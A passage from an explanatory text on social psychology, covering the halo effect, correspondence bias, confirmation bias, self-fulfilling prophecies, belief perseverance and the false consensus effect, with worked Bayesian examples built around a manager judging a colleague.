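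The students seem to have been wrong about how their liking for the lecturer was connected to their other ratings of him. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking had affected those ratings, and most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen him act cold said, on balance, that these features had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the features may really have put these students off, but then the students who saw him act friendly were wrong to think that the same features had made no difference to them.

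This makes the halo effect hard to correct by introspection. Suppose the manager dislikes her colleague because his reports are late, and therefore begins to find his voice irritating. She may later cite his voice as a separate reason for disliking him, and so count one complaint as two.

The halo effect doesn't appear in every judgement. In *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025) tested whether physically attractive students accused of misconduct were judged more favourably, and did not consistently find that they were.

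### Trait beliefs and faces

People also use their beliefs about traits when they judge strangers' faces. In *The conceptual structure of face impressions*, Stolier, Hehman and colleagues (2018) asked people how closely they thought traits were related, and had them rate faces on the same traits. A person who believed more strongly that trustworthy people are intelligent, for instance, would give a face more similar ratings on those two traits. In a further experiment, people who thought two traits were more closely related also relied on more similar facial features to judge them.

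Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020), in *Trait knowledge forms a common structure across social cognition*, found that the same beliefs about which traits go together predicted how people judged faces, familiar people and social groups. They also found evidence that people learn these beliefs partly from how traits actually go together, and to that extent the beliefs are reasonable prior knowledge. But a correct belief that honest people tend to be kind is little help in judging whether a stranger is kind if someone has inferred his honesty from his face.

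### Do personality ratings describe people or words?

Psychologists measure personality largely by asking people to rate themselves or others from memory. If raters fill gaps in memory with beliefs about which traits go together, the traits that psychologists find in the ratings may partly reflect those beliefs. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued in 1979 and 1980 that this happens on a large scale. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, ratings from memory reflect similarities in the meanings of words more than how the people being rated behaved.

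Shweder and D'Andrade's test needs three sets of data. Observers record each person's behaviour as it happens, and raters later describe the same people from memory. Other participants judge how similar in meaning the words for the behaviours are. If the raters' memories are accurate, two behaviours should correlate about as strongly in the ratings as in the records. Shweder and D'Andrade found that correlations in the ratings matched the judgements of meaning much better than they matched the records.

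Theodore Newcomb had found a similar discrepancy in the 1920s among boys at a summer camp. Behaviours that supposedly belonged to the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.14 in daily records, but 0.49 in the counsellors' later ratings. Saal (1980) recounts that Newcomb called this a "logical error" and attributed it to "logical presuppositions in the minds of the raters". For example, a counsellor who remembered that a boy talked a lot might also rate him as sociable, even if the boy usually ate alone.

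Jack Block and his colleagues replied in 1979 that a match between ratings and word meanings is ambiguous. We may think of "talkative" and "sociable" as similar because talkative people usually are sociable. If so, a rater who follows the meanings will also follow the facts. Block's group also questioned whether the on-the-spot records were a good enough standard for judging memory.

The quality of the records matters because random error pulls correlations towards zero. The standard formula is:

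observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. Suppose two behaviours truly correlate at 0.49, but a boy's behaviour varies so much from day to day that each record has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation will be 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.15, which is almost exactly the figure Newcomb found in his daily records. The reliability of 0.3 is invented, but the example shows that the counsellors could have been right about the boys even though their ratings disagreed with the records.

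Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, object that word meanings affect observation as well as memory, because an observer who writes down "criticised" has already chosen a word for what happened. If the form allows only one word for each act, the observer must record a hostile criticism as either hostile or critical, which makes the two behaviours look less connected than they were. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, add that a verb such as "interrupted" describes something a person did in a situation, whereas an adjective such as "rude" describes the person. They propose that similarity of meaning does not distort ratings that use verbs.

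Shweder and D'Andrade treated personality traits as largely a fiction. That seems too strong, because people who know the same person often agree to some extent about what he is like. Knowing that "talkative" is close in meaning to "sociable" would not tell two raters that Tom is more talkative than Harry. It is much more plausible that raters lean on word meanings when they remember little. If the manager gives her colleague low marks for being careful, organised, thorough and punctual, she may be basing all four ratings on one late report.

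### From what people do to what they are like

People often infer a lasting trait or attitude from behaviour that the situation is enough to explain. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, and many also call it the fundamental attribution error. The classic experiment comes from Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. As Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)* describes it, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by another student. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that an instructor had assigned it. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The averages were:

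| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The two figures in the bottom row differ by 21 points, so readers treated even an assigned essay as some evidence of the writer's opinion. They did make some allowance for the assignment, since the gap was 42 points when the writer had a choice. They made more allowance when the essay took the unpopular side. Learning that an instructor had assigned the side moved their estimate by about 15 points for essays supporting Castro, but by only 5 or 6 for essays opposing him. Jones and Harris had predicted this, reasoning that an observer learns more about someone from a free choice when few people would make it.

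Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, part of the same course material, reports that researchers have replicated the bias for more than 30 years, including with other attitudes. Culture seems to affect how well people correct for it. In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean students also showed the bias, but made more allowance for the writer's constraints than Americans did after experiencing those constraints themselves.

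Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) found a similar error using a quiz game. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to ask questions and the other to answer them. The questioner wrote ten difficult questions on subjects she knew about, and the contestant answered about four of them correctly. Both players then rated their own and each other's general knowledge on a 100-point scale, where 50 was the average student at their university. Observers made the same ratings after watching a game.

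| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Contestants | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| Observers | 82.1 | 48.9 |

Almost anyone can think of ten facts that a stranger doesn't know, but only the questioner had the chance. She never had to reveal what she didn't know, while the contestant could hardly avoid revealing gaps. As Ross and colleagues put it, the players saw a biased sample of each other's knowledge. Questioners knew how many subjects they had avoided, and they rated the two players about equally.

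Gibbins and Walker (1996) replicated the result in Australia in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, but suggested that contestants were being modest. Modesty may well explain some of the contestants' ratings, but it doesn't explain why observers, who had no need to be modest, rated the questioners even higher.

### Correcting for the situation

Daniel Gilbert proposed that people judge someone's character in three steps. They identify what the person is doing ("she is fidgeting"), infer a trait ("she is an anxious person"), and then correct for the situation ("but the interviewer is asking embarrassing questions"). He thought the first two steps need little effort but the correction needs attention. If he was right, a distracted observer should still infer the trait but make less allowance for the situation.

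Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull tested this prediction in *On cognitive busyness* (1988). Participants watched silent clips of a woman who looked anxious as she talked to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics of conversation, which were embarrassing for some participants, such as sexual fantasies, and mild for others, such as travel. Participants who only had to watch judged her to be a less anxious person if the topics were embarrassing. Those who also had to memorise the topics made much less allowance for them, even though they were rehearsing the information that could explain her behaviour.

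Krull later showed that the order of the steps depends on what people want to know. When he asked participants how frightening the conversation was, instead of how anxious the woman was, they started with the situation. If they were busy, they failed to correct for her personality. A hurried manager who first asks what was wrong with the department that week might therefore excuse a man who really is careless.

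### When is the inference reasonable?

Whether readers of an assigned essay make a mistake depends partly on how much freedom they think the writer had. A student who hated Castro might have asked for another topic, or written something feeble. Suppose a reader believes that one student in ten supports Castro, so that the starting odds are 1 to 9. If every student would obey the instructor and write equally well, the essay has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 10 per cent. But suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the instruction was only a suggestion, which 90 per cent of Castro's supporters would follow but only 10 per cent of his opponents. The probability of getting such an essay is then:

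from a supporter: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95

from an opponent: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, so the probability that the writer supports Castro should rise from 10 to about 16 per cent. The reader's inference from the assigned essay is correct because she was unsure how strong the pressure was.

If she badly misjudges the pressure, her conclusion will be wrong even though her reasoning is sound. People seem to underestimate such pressure, as the Yale students did when they predicted the results of Milgram's experiment. Anyone who shared their assumption would naturally conclude that the participants who obeyed to the end were unusually cruel. Telling such a person how most people behave in that experiment would do more good than asking her to reason more carefully.

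But uncertainty about the situation can't explain all the evidence. In Gilbert's experiment, the busy participants knew the topics as well as the others did and had no reason to think them less embarrassing. They made less allowance for the topics because they were distracted. Correspondence bias therefore seems to have at least two sources. People underestimate how strong situations are, and they sometimes fail to use what they know about a situation. The manager may not know that the finance department sent her colleague the figures late, or she may know it and be too busy to consider it.

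### Explaining oneself and explaining others

In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour mainly by the situation and other people's by character. For example, a manager might blame traffic when she is late but carelessness when her colleague is. For decades, textbooks treated this actor-observer difference as well established.

Bertram Malle then combined the results of 173 studies in *The actor-observer asymmetry in attribution* (2006). The average difference was close to zero, between about −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), depending on how he calculated it. The expected pattern appeared for bad outcomes, where people blamed the situation more for their own behaviour than observers did. For good outcomes it reversed, and people gave their own character more credit than observers did. This looks more like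 a wish to appear in a good light than a general difference between the two points of view.

Malle's result doesn't count against correspondence bias. Jones and Harris compared readers' conclusions with what an assigned essay could reasonably show, whereas Malle compared how people explain their own actions with how observers explain them. If people and their observers overestimate the role of character equally, their explanations won't differ, even though both are wrong.

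Malle also thinks that sorting explanations into "person" and "situation" misses how people usually explain deliberate acts, which is by giving reasons. "He sent it late because he wanted to check the March figures" refers to neither a trait nor an outside pressure. In later studies with Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson, he found that people gave more reasons for their own actions than observers did. Observers more often mentioned background causes, such as the person's upbringing or habits. So people may explain themselves and others differently, though not in the way Jones and Nisbett described.

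### Can character change?

A conclusion about someone's character affects later judgements more if the observer thinks character is permanent. Carol Dweck, Chi-yue Chiu and Ying-yi Hong call the belief that personal qualities are fixed an entity theory, and the belief that they can develop an incremental theory. They identify which theory someone holds by asking, for example, how far the person agrees that people cannot do much to change the kind of person they are.

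*Lay dispositionism and implicit theories of personality* (1997) reported that students who thought character was fixed, rather than changeable, drew stronger conclusions about people's traits from their behaviour. They also predicted future behaviour from those traits more confidently, both in the United States and in Hong Kong. Because people who hold the two theories may differ in other ways, the researchers also tried to change participants' theories. Participants' judgements changed too, although the researchers called this evidence preliminary.

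Similar differences appear in judgements of groups. Sheri Levy, Steven Stroessner and Dweck reported in 1998 that people who thought character was fixed agreed more strongly with common stereotypes. They also judged an unfamiliar group more extremely after reading about its members' behaviour. In 2011 Eran Halperin and his colleagues had Israeli Jews read an article which argued either that violent groups can change or that they cannot. Those who read that groups can change had a better opinion of Palestinians and were more willing to compromise for peace.

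Readers of such articles may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, as in the experiments on perception that Firestone and Scholl criticised. The effects may also be smaller than they appear. Large trials of Dweck's best-known claim, that pupils do better at school if they learn that intelligence can grow, found average effects much smaller than the early studies suggested.

A belief that character is fixed also affects how long old evidence should count. Suppose that three years ago the manager had good grounds for putting the chance that her colleague was careless at 80 per cent, and has since learned nothing about his work. If carelessness never changes, she should still say 80 per cent. If a careless employee has a one in five chance of reforming each year, and nobody relapses, she should now say:

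0.80 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.41

If most careless people reform, a manager's old opinion that an employee is careless is more likely wrong than right, even if he has done nothing in front of her to change it. But if careless people hardly ever reform, a manager who assumes that they do will give him an important report too soon.

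## How does a belief about a person produce its own evidence?

A manager who decided three years ago that her colleague is careless gets new evidence about him every week, when she asks him questions, reads his reports and sees how he behaves towards her. But her belief can affect what she learns each time, and it can survive even if she discovers that her original grounds for it were false. Belief-consistent processing, which many psychologists call confirmation bias, is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes.

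### The questions people ask

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, told 58 women that they were about to interview a stranger. Some had to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. Each woman picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Eleven of the 26 suited someone already known to be an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten suited a known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?" The other five were neutral.

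Women testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions than women testing for introversion, who chose more of the introvert ones. The test statistics imply that each difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Hearing that a personality test supported the description made little difference to the women's choices.

In a second experiment, 40 women interviewed 40 others, and twelve judges who didn't know the experiment's purpose listened to recordings of only the answers. The judges thought the interviewees sounded more outgoing if the interviewer had been testing for extraversion. Snyder and Swann had assigned the women at random, so personality differences are unlikely to explain the result.

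The question about the party takes for granted that the person livens up parties. Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, report that interviewees nearly always went along with such assumptions, even when their answers misrepresented what they were like. Suppose that 95 per cent of extraverts and 95 per cent of introverts can think of some way to liven up a party. An answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the interviewer learns nothing from it about whether the person is extraverted. If she instead asks whether the person enjoys large parties, and 80 per cent of extraverts and 30 per cent of introverts would say yes, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of extraversion and a "no" about 0.3. She can therefore get evidence against her belief even though she asked only about extraversion.

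Loaded questions can also mislead people who overhear them. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that observers treat such a question as evidence because they assume the questioner had a reason to ask it. If the manager asks her colleague in a meeting why he never checks his figures, the others may conclude, even before he answers, that he never does.

Yaacov Trope, Miriam Bassok and Eve Alon objected that Snyder and Swann's participants had to choose from a list someone else had written. Left to themselves, they might not have asked loaded questions at all. Swann and Giuliano therefore had 49 students write their own questions, five for each of two personality descriptions. On average they wrote:

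| Trait the student was testing for | Questions seeking that trait | Questions seeking its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 1.04 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 0.83 | 2.25 |

This answers the objection only in part, though Swann and Giuliano thought it settled it. Students did ask about a trait more often when they were testing for it than when they were testing for its opposite. But those testing for submissiveness or introversion still wrote more than twice as many questions about the opposite trait as about the trait they were testing for. The students' questions were also all less loaded than those on the original list. For example, one student asked whether the person would be inclined to liven things up at a party, and a shy person can answer no to that.

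Swann and Giuliano suspected that people ask loaded questions mainly when they are already confident in their belief. In another experiment, 68 students chose eight questions from a list of 20 to ask someone a personality test had classed as an extravert or an introvert. Students who read that the test was extremely accurate chose an average of 4.7 questions that favoured its result and 3.3 that favoured the opposite. Those who read that it was wrong almost as often as right chose 3.9 and 4.1. The confident students also chose more of the loaded questions that favoured the result. But the students were again choosing from a prepared list, so we still don't know how often confident people would think of such questions themselves.

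### Interpreting the same performance

Even if people ask fair questions, they can interpret the answers unfairly. In 1983 John Darley and Paget Gross showed Princeton students a film of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah. Some saw her in a wealthy suburb and read that her parents had professional jobs. Others saw her in a poor urban neighbourhood and read that her parents did manual work. Students who had only this information judged her ability to be close to the level of her school year, whichever background they had seen.

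Other students also watched Hannah take an oral test, in which she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. Those who thought her family was well off now placed her above the level for her year, and those who thought it was poor placed her below it. Both groups cited her answers as evidence. Students who thought she was well off also tended to rate the test as harder and to credit her with more correct answers.

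The same mixed performance therefore moved the two groups' ratings of Hannah's ability apart. We would expect this if students counted their beliefs about social class again each time they interpreted an answer. But the two groups may have held different opinions of her from the start and thought it unfair to judge a child by her neighbourhood, so the test gave them an excuse to say what they already thought. That would account for their ratings, but it doesn't easily explain why they disagreed about how many questions she had answered correctly.

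The finding is also less secure than its fame suggests. In 1995 Reuben Baron, Linda Albright and Thomas Malloy repeated the study and got a different result. Their participants relied on social class when they had little else to go on, but not when they had clear information about the child's performance. A belief about someone's background probably has most influence when the evidence is ambiguous.

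### How the other person responds

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money.

In a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid, 51 men each talked by telephone for about ten minutes with a woman they had never met. Each man had a photograph that he thought showed his partner, but it showed a different woman, whom other people had rated as attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs. Judges who heard only the women's side of the conversation thought a woman sounded friendlier and more sociable if her partner believed she was attractive. Other judges, who heard only the men, thought the men who believed their partner was attractive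 sounded warmer and livelier too. The women were probably responding to how the men spoke to them.

The experiment covered only one short call between strangers. When Susan Andersen and Sandra Bem ran a similar experiment in 1981, the results depended on how far participants described themselves in conventionally masculine or feminine terms. People can also resist what others expect of them. In 1984 William Swann and Robin Ely found that interviewees who were sure of their own personality usually got the interviewer to change her mind. Interviewees came to act as the interviewer expected mainly when she was certain of her belief about them and they were unsure of their own personality.

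The best-known study of a self-fulfilling prophecy is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. They gave an intelligence test to children in 18 classes at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They then named about a fifth of the children, whom they had picked at random. After eight months the named children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly all of this difference came from the two youngest years, where the named children gained about 15 and 10 points more than their classmates.

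Robert Thorndike objected that the test did not suit such young children. Some of their initial scores were implausibly low, so large gains could have come from measurement error. Later experiments found much smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 of them in 1984 and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before hearing the false information. It was close to zero when they had known them longer, apparently because teachers who already had their own evidence gave little weight to a researcher's list.

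Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in 2005 and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small, with typical correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in pupils' achievement that the effects account for, about 1 to 4 per cent. The effects also seemed more likely to fade than to build up over the years. Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be much larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, and considered it unclear whether teachers' expectations affect intelligence.

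Teachers' expectations predict pupils' later results much better than these small effects would suggest. According to Jussim and Harber, this may be mainly because the expectations are accurate. A teacher who expects a child to do well in mathematics has usually seen some of the child's work. If we compared only her expectation in September with the child's mark in June, we would mistake much of her accuracy for influence. Researchers therefore have to give teachers false expectations, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did, or allow for pupils' earlier results.

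### When the original evidence turns out to be false

Belief perseverance occurs when people keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes, one real and one invented in each pair, and asked them to pick the real ones. The experimenter then told each student that he or she had got 24, 17 or 10 right, but he had decided these scores in advance, regardless of the student's choices.

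Afterwards the experimenter explained this in full. Students who had heard the high score still rated their past and future performance higher than students who had heard the low score rated theirs, although the two groups should now have had the same opinion of their ability on average. Students who had watched someone else receive the feedback and the explanation made the same mistake about that person.

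Ross and Lepper suggested that people look for explanations of what they have heard, and that these explanations outlast it. Suppose a student begins with even odds that she is good at judging character, and that a high score has a likelihood ratio of 4. The score reminds her of two occasions when she judged a friend correctly, which she counts as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. Her odds rise to:

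1 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9

When she learns that the score was false, she removes the 4 and is left with odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69 per cent. The memories may be accurate, but she thought of them only because of the score. With a low score she might have remembered two occasions when she misjudged a friend.

In a 1980 study by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read about two firefighters whose records suggested either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Participants continued to believe in the link suggested by the records they had read, even after learning that both cases were invented. Explaining the link in writing made the belief more persistent.

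Belief perseverance has held up better than Darley and Gross's finding. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler replicated it in 2007, but found that people gave up their belief if the experimenter told them that the test was bogus as well as the score. In the original study, explaining perseverance to the students who had taken the test was generally enough to correct their view of themselves. The manager may therefore need to do more than learn that the finance department caused the late report. If the late report started her thinking about her colleague's untidy notes and forgotten meetings, she also has to consider whether they would have struck her without it.

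### Do many biases come from a few basic beliefs?

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that psychologists have given separate names to many results of a single process. They propose that people hold a few basic beliefs and then process information in ways that are consistent with them. Their list traces 17 biases to six beliefs. It includes these four:

| Bias | Basic belief | How the belief could produce the bias |
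|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot: seeing bias more readily in others than in oneself | "I make correct assessments of the world" | People see little need to check their own judgements, but don't trust other people's in the same way |
| Hostile media bias: opposing partisans each think the same news report is slanted against them | "I make correct assessments of the world" | If my view is correct, a report that differs from it must be biased |
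| Self-serving bias: taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure | "I am good" | Success is what I expected, but failure makes me look for an outside cause |
| Correspondence bias | "People's attributes (not context) shape outcomes" | People look for a trait and give too little weight to the situation |

Many psychologists attribute the self-serving bias to a wish to feel good about oneself. Oeberst and Imhoff accept that such wishes can strengthen a bias, but think it would occur without them. Snyder and Swann's participants had nothing to gain from finding an extravert, yet their questions favoured the trait they were testing for.

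The basic beliefs could also arise without a motive. People are right about ordinary things all day, such as that night will follow day or where they left their keys. They also miss many of their mistakes. If a court imprisons a harmless man because it thinks him dangerous, he has no chance to show that he would have hurt nobody. People therefore naturally conclude that they generally judge things correctly. They don't experience other people's successful judgements in the same way, so they have less reason to trust other people's judgement.

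This argument works better for "I make correct assessments" than for "I am good". Oeberst and Imhoff set out the steps in detail for only two of their six beliefs, and "I am good" isn't one of them. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, object that people plainly want to believe they are good. Showing that belief-consistent processing can happen without a motive doesn't show where this belief comes from.

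A further weakness is that almost any bias can be restated as a belief. Saying that people explain behaviour by character because they believe character explains behaviour adds very little. The proposal is more informative when one belief accounts for several biases, because it then makes a prediction that could fail. If the bias blind spot and the hostile media bias come from the same belief, people who show one strongly should tend to show the other too. Oeberst and Imhoff also predict that people will favour a group they think is good even if they don't belong to it. They offer these predictions for others to test.

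Oeberst and Imhoff say their account differs from Bayes' rule because they think a belief also changes what the evidence seems to show, as when the manager counted her opinion of her colleague twice.

### When evidence and conclusion adjust to each other

Simon and Read offer a rival explanation, which they call coherence-based reasoning. They represent a person's beliefs, feelings and pieces of evidence as points in a network. A positive link joins two things that go together, and a negative link joins two that conflict. Each point strengthens or weakens those it is linked to, until the whole network settles into a state that fits together as well as possible. In simplified form:

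coherence = sum, over all linked pairs, of (strength of one × weight of the link × strength of the other)

A study by Esch, which Fritz Heider described in 1958, shows how a belief about a person produces its own evidence. In it, Bob thinks Jim is stupid, but he admires some poems and then discovers that Jim wrote them. If we score Bob's opinion of Jim as −1, his opinion of the poems as +1 and the link between a poet and his work as +1, the coherence is their product, −1. Bob can raise it to +1 by thinking better of Jim or worse of the poems. When participants were asked what Bob would do, 46 per cent said he would think better of Jim and 29 per cent said he would think worse of the poems.

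Both changes make Bob's opinions coherent, but Simon and Read consider only one reasonable. The poems are good evidence about Jim, but Bob's opinion of Jim shouldn't affect how good he thinks the poems are. A process that makes beliefs fit together therefore produces sensible conclusions in some cases and biased ones in others. The study is only suggestive, because participants were predicting what Bob would do and their theory of him may have been wrong.

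Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people decide legal cases. In 1999 Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked participants to judge an invented libel suit, in which a company blamed its collapse on rumours a shareholder had posted online. The case depended on six disputed points, such as whether the rumours were true and whether they had caused the collapse. Participants gave their opinions on similar points before they saw the case and again when they decided it. The average correlation between these opinions and the verdict rose from 0.13 to 0.62, as participants came to see points that had little to do with one another as supporting the same side.

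In another version, some participants read that Smith was a conscientious investor, and others that he ruined companies to buy them cheaply. Those who read that he ruined companies were more likely to think he had meant harm and to decide against him. They also differed from the others on matters his character could hardly affect, including the importance of free speech on the internet. Participants did not notice that their opinions had changed. When Holyoak and Simon asked them to recall their original opinions, they gave answers close to their new ones.

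Simon and Read argue that Oeberst and Imhoff cannot easily explain this, because their account covers only one belief and one new piece of information at a time. Oeberst and Imhoff could reply that participants first came to believe that Smith was guilty and then interpreted everything else accordingly. But their account starts with a belief already in place, and doesn't explain how the belief forms from the evidence while also changing how people interpret that evidence.

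Coherence-based reasoning covers more cases, which also makes it harder to refute. If the manager's careless colleague hands in an excellent report, she may think better of him or decide that somebody helped him, and either would make her beliefs more coherent. The theory predicts which she will do only if researchers first measure how strong her beliefs are. Simon and Read built computer models that make such predictions. For one case, about a student accused of cheating, the model's results correlated at 0.68 with participants' ratings. This is encouraging, but the researchers also chose which beliefs to include and how to link them.

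Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, now treat belief-consistent processing as a special case of the rival theory, coherence-based reasoning. They expect a strong belief to change how people interpret evidence while changing little itself. A weak belief, such as one an experimenter has just suggested, should have this effect only if it doesn't conflict with people's other beliefs and there is no clear evidence against it.

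That compromise is plausible but still needs testing, because most experiments measure either how people treat the evidence or how much their belief changes, not both. One result is already hard to reconcile with it. In 2012 Lars Hall and his colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire, and many people then defended the opposite of what they had answered. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that these people may have been trying not to look confused, or may not have cared much about the study.

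Simon and Read also suggest that evidence should matter more if it arrives before a person's beliefs have settled. An excellent report in her colleague's first month might convince the manager that he was careful, but the same report three years later might only make her suspect that someone had helped him.

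## How far do people judge others by themselves?

Beliefs about someone usually begin with something the person did or a group he belongs to. But people often have to predict a stranger's reaction without knowing either. A manager who needs a new employee to work on a Saturday may ask herself whether she would mind, and expect him to feel the same way. Estimating what others think, feel or know from one's own thoughts, feelings or knowledge is called social projection.

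### The sandwich boards

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, a pair of signs that hang from the shoulders. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse without losing the course credit they had come for. Each student decided in private and then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

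| Sign | Share who agreed | Estimate of that share by those who agreed | Estimate of that share by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

Averaged over the two signs, students who agreed thought 62 per cent would agree, and those who refused thought 67 per cent would refuse. Each group believed it was in the majority, which Ross and colleagues called the false consensus effect.

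The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so people can show it without overestimating how many others are like them. The students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign guessed that 61 per cent of students would agree, when 70 per cent did. Similarly, a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, but his estimate is probably higher than other people's.

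The students also judged the personalities of two people who had supposedly taken part earlier, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Most of this difference disappeared once Ross and colleagues allowed for how common each student thought the two choices were. Projection can therefore contribute to correspondence bias, because someone who thinks almost anyone would refuse to wear the sign will look for something unusual in the character of a person who wears it.

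Later researchers have found the effect many times. Brian Mullen and his colleagues combined 115 tests of it in 1985 and found an average correlation of 0.31 between people's own responses and their estimates of other people's. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated two of the original paper's questionnaires with far more people. In one, 7,205 participants imagined that a supermarket had secretly filmed them praising it and wanted to use the film as an advertisement. Those who would allow this thought that 69 per cent of others would too, while those who would refuse put the figure at 43 per cent. In the other, 7,827 participants chose between paying a speeding fine and contesting it in court. Those who would pay thought that 72 per cent of others would too, while those who would contest it put the figure at 49 per cent. Both effects were slightly larger than in 1977. The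 project did not repeat the sandwich-board request, so these replications concern only what people say they would do.

The effect is also stronger for some habits and preferences than for others. In another of the 1977 studies, students who preferred brown bread thought that 53 per cent of students shared their taste, while those who preferred white thought that 37 per cent preferred brown. But students who played tennis every week and students who didn't gave almost the same estimate of how many played, perhaps because both groups had seen how busy the courts were.

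### Is one's own choice evidence about others?

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that both groups of students could have been reasonable, even though they couldn't both have been right about how many people would wear the sign. A student who has just agreed to wear the sign has learned how one student responds to the request. If she knows little else, she should now expect more students to agree than she did before.

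Suppose that at first she considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, so that her best estimate is 50. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Her own "yes" is four times as likely if 80 per cent of students would agree as if only 20 per cent would, so the higher percentages become more probable. If we apply Bayes' rule to every possible percentage and average the results, we get a simple formula:

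expected share of yes = (yes choices seen + 1) ÷ (all choices seen + 2)

Her own choice counts as one of those she has seen, so her estimate should be:

if she chose yes: (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3, or about 67 per cent

if she chose no: (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3, or about 33 per cent

Two students who reason perfectly can therefore give estimates that differ by 33 points just because they made different choices. The average estimates in the sandwich-board study were 62 and 33 per cent, a difference of 29 points, so that result alone doesn't show that anyone projected too much.

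But a student's own choice should matter less as she learns about others. Suppose each of the two students also sees nine other people decide, of whom four say yes and five say no. Their estimates should then be:

if she chose yes: (5 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 50 per cent

if she chose no: (4 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 42 per cent

The gap has fallen from 33 points to 8. After 98 other people it should be about one point.

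The Stanford students had lived among other students for months or years, and must have known something about how easily other students were embarrassed. Knowing this is like having already seen some of the others' choices, so the reasonable gap was probably smaller than 33 points. We can't say how much smaller, because we don't know exactly what they knew. To find out whether people project too much, researchers have to control what participants know about others.

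### Do people project more than they should?

In one experiment in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994), 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. A computer also showed them the answer of another participant, supposedly picked at random. The students then gave a final estimate.

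When a student and a stranger give opposite answers, the evidence is one "yes" and one "no", so the student's estimate of how many people would agree shouldn't depend on which of them said yes. But students who agreed while the stranger disagreed estimated that 59 per cent of people would agree, and students who disagreed while the stranger agreed estimated 47 per cent. Overall, a student's own answer changed the final estimate by about 21 points, and the stranger's answer changed it by less than 10. Students also expected the stranger to assume that other people would give the same answer as the stranger did, but recognising this tendency in someone else didn't lead them to correct their own estimates.

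They may have had some reason to trust their own answer more. A person knows how strongly she felt and whether she answered honestly, but knows neither about a stranger. This could justify some extra weight, though it is hard to see why it should justify twice as much.

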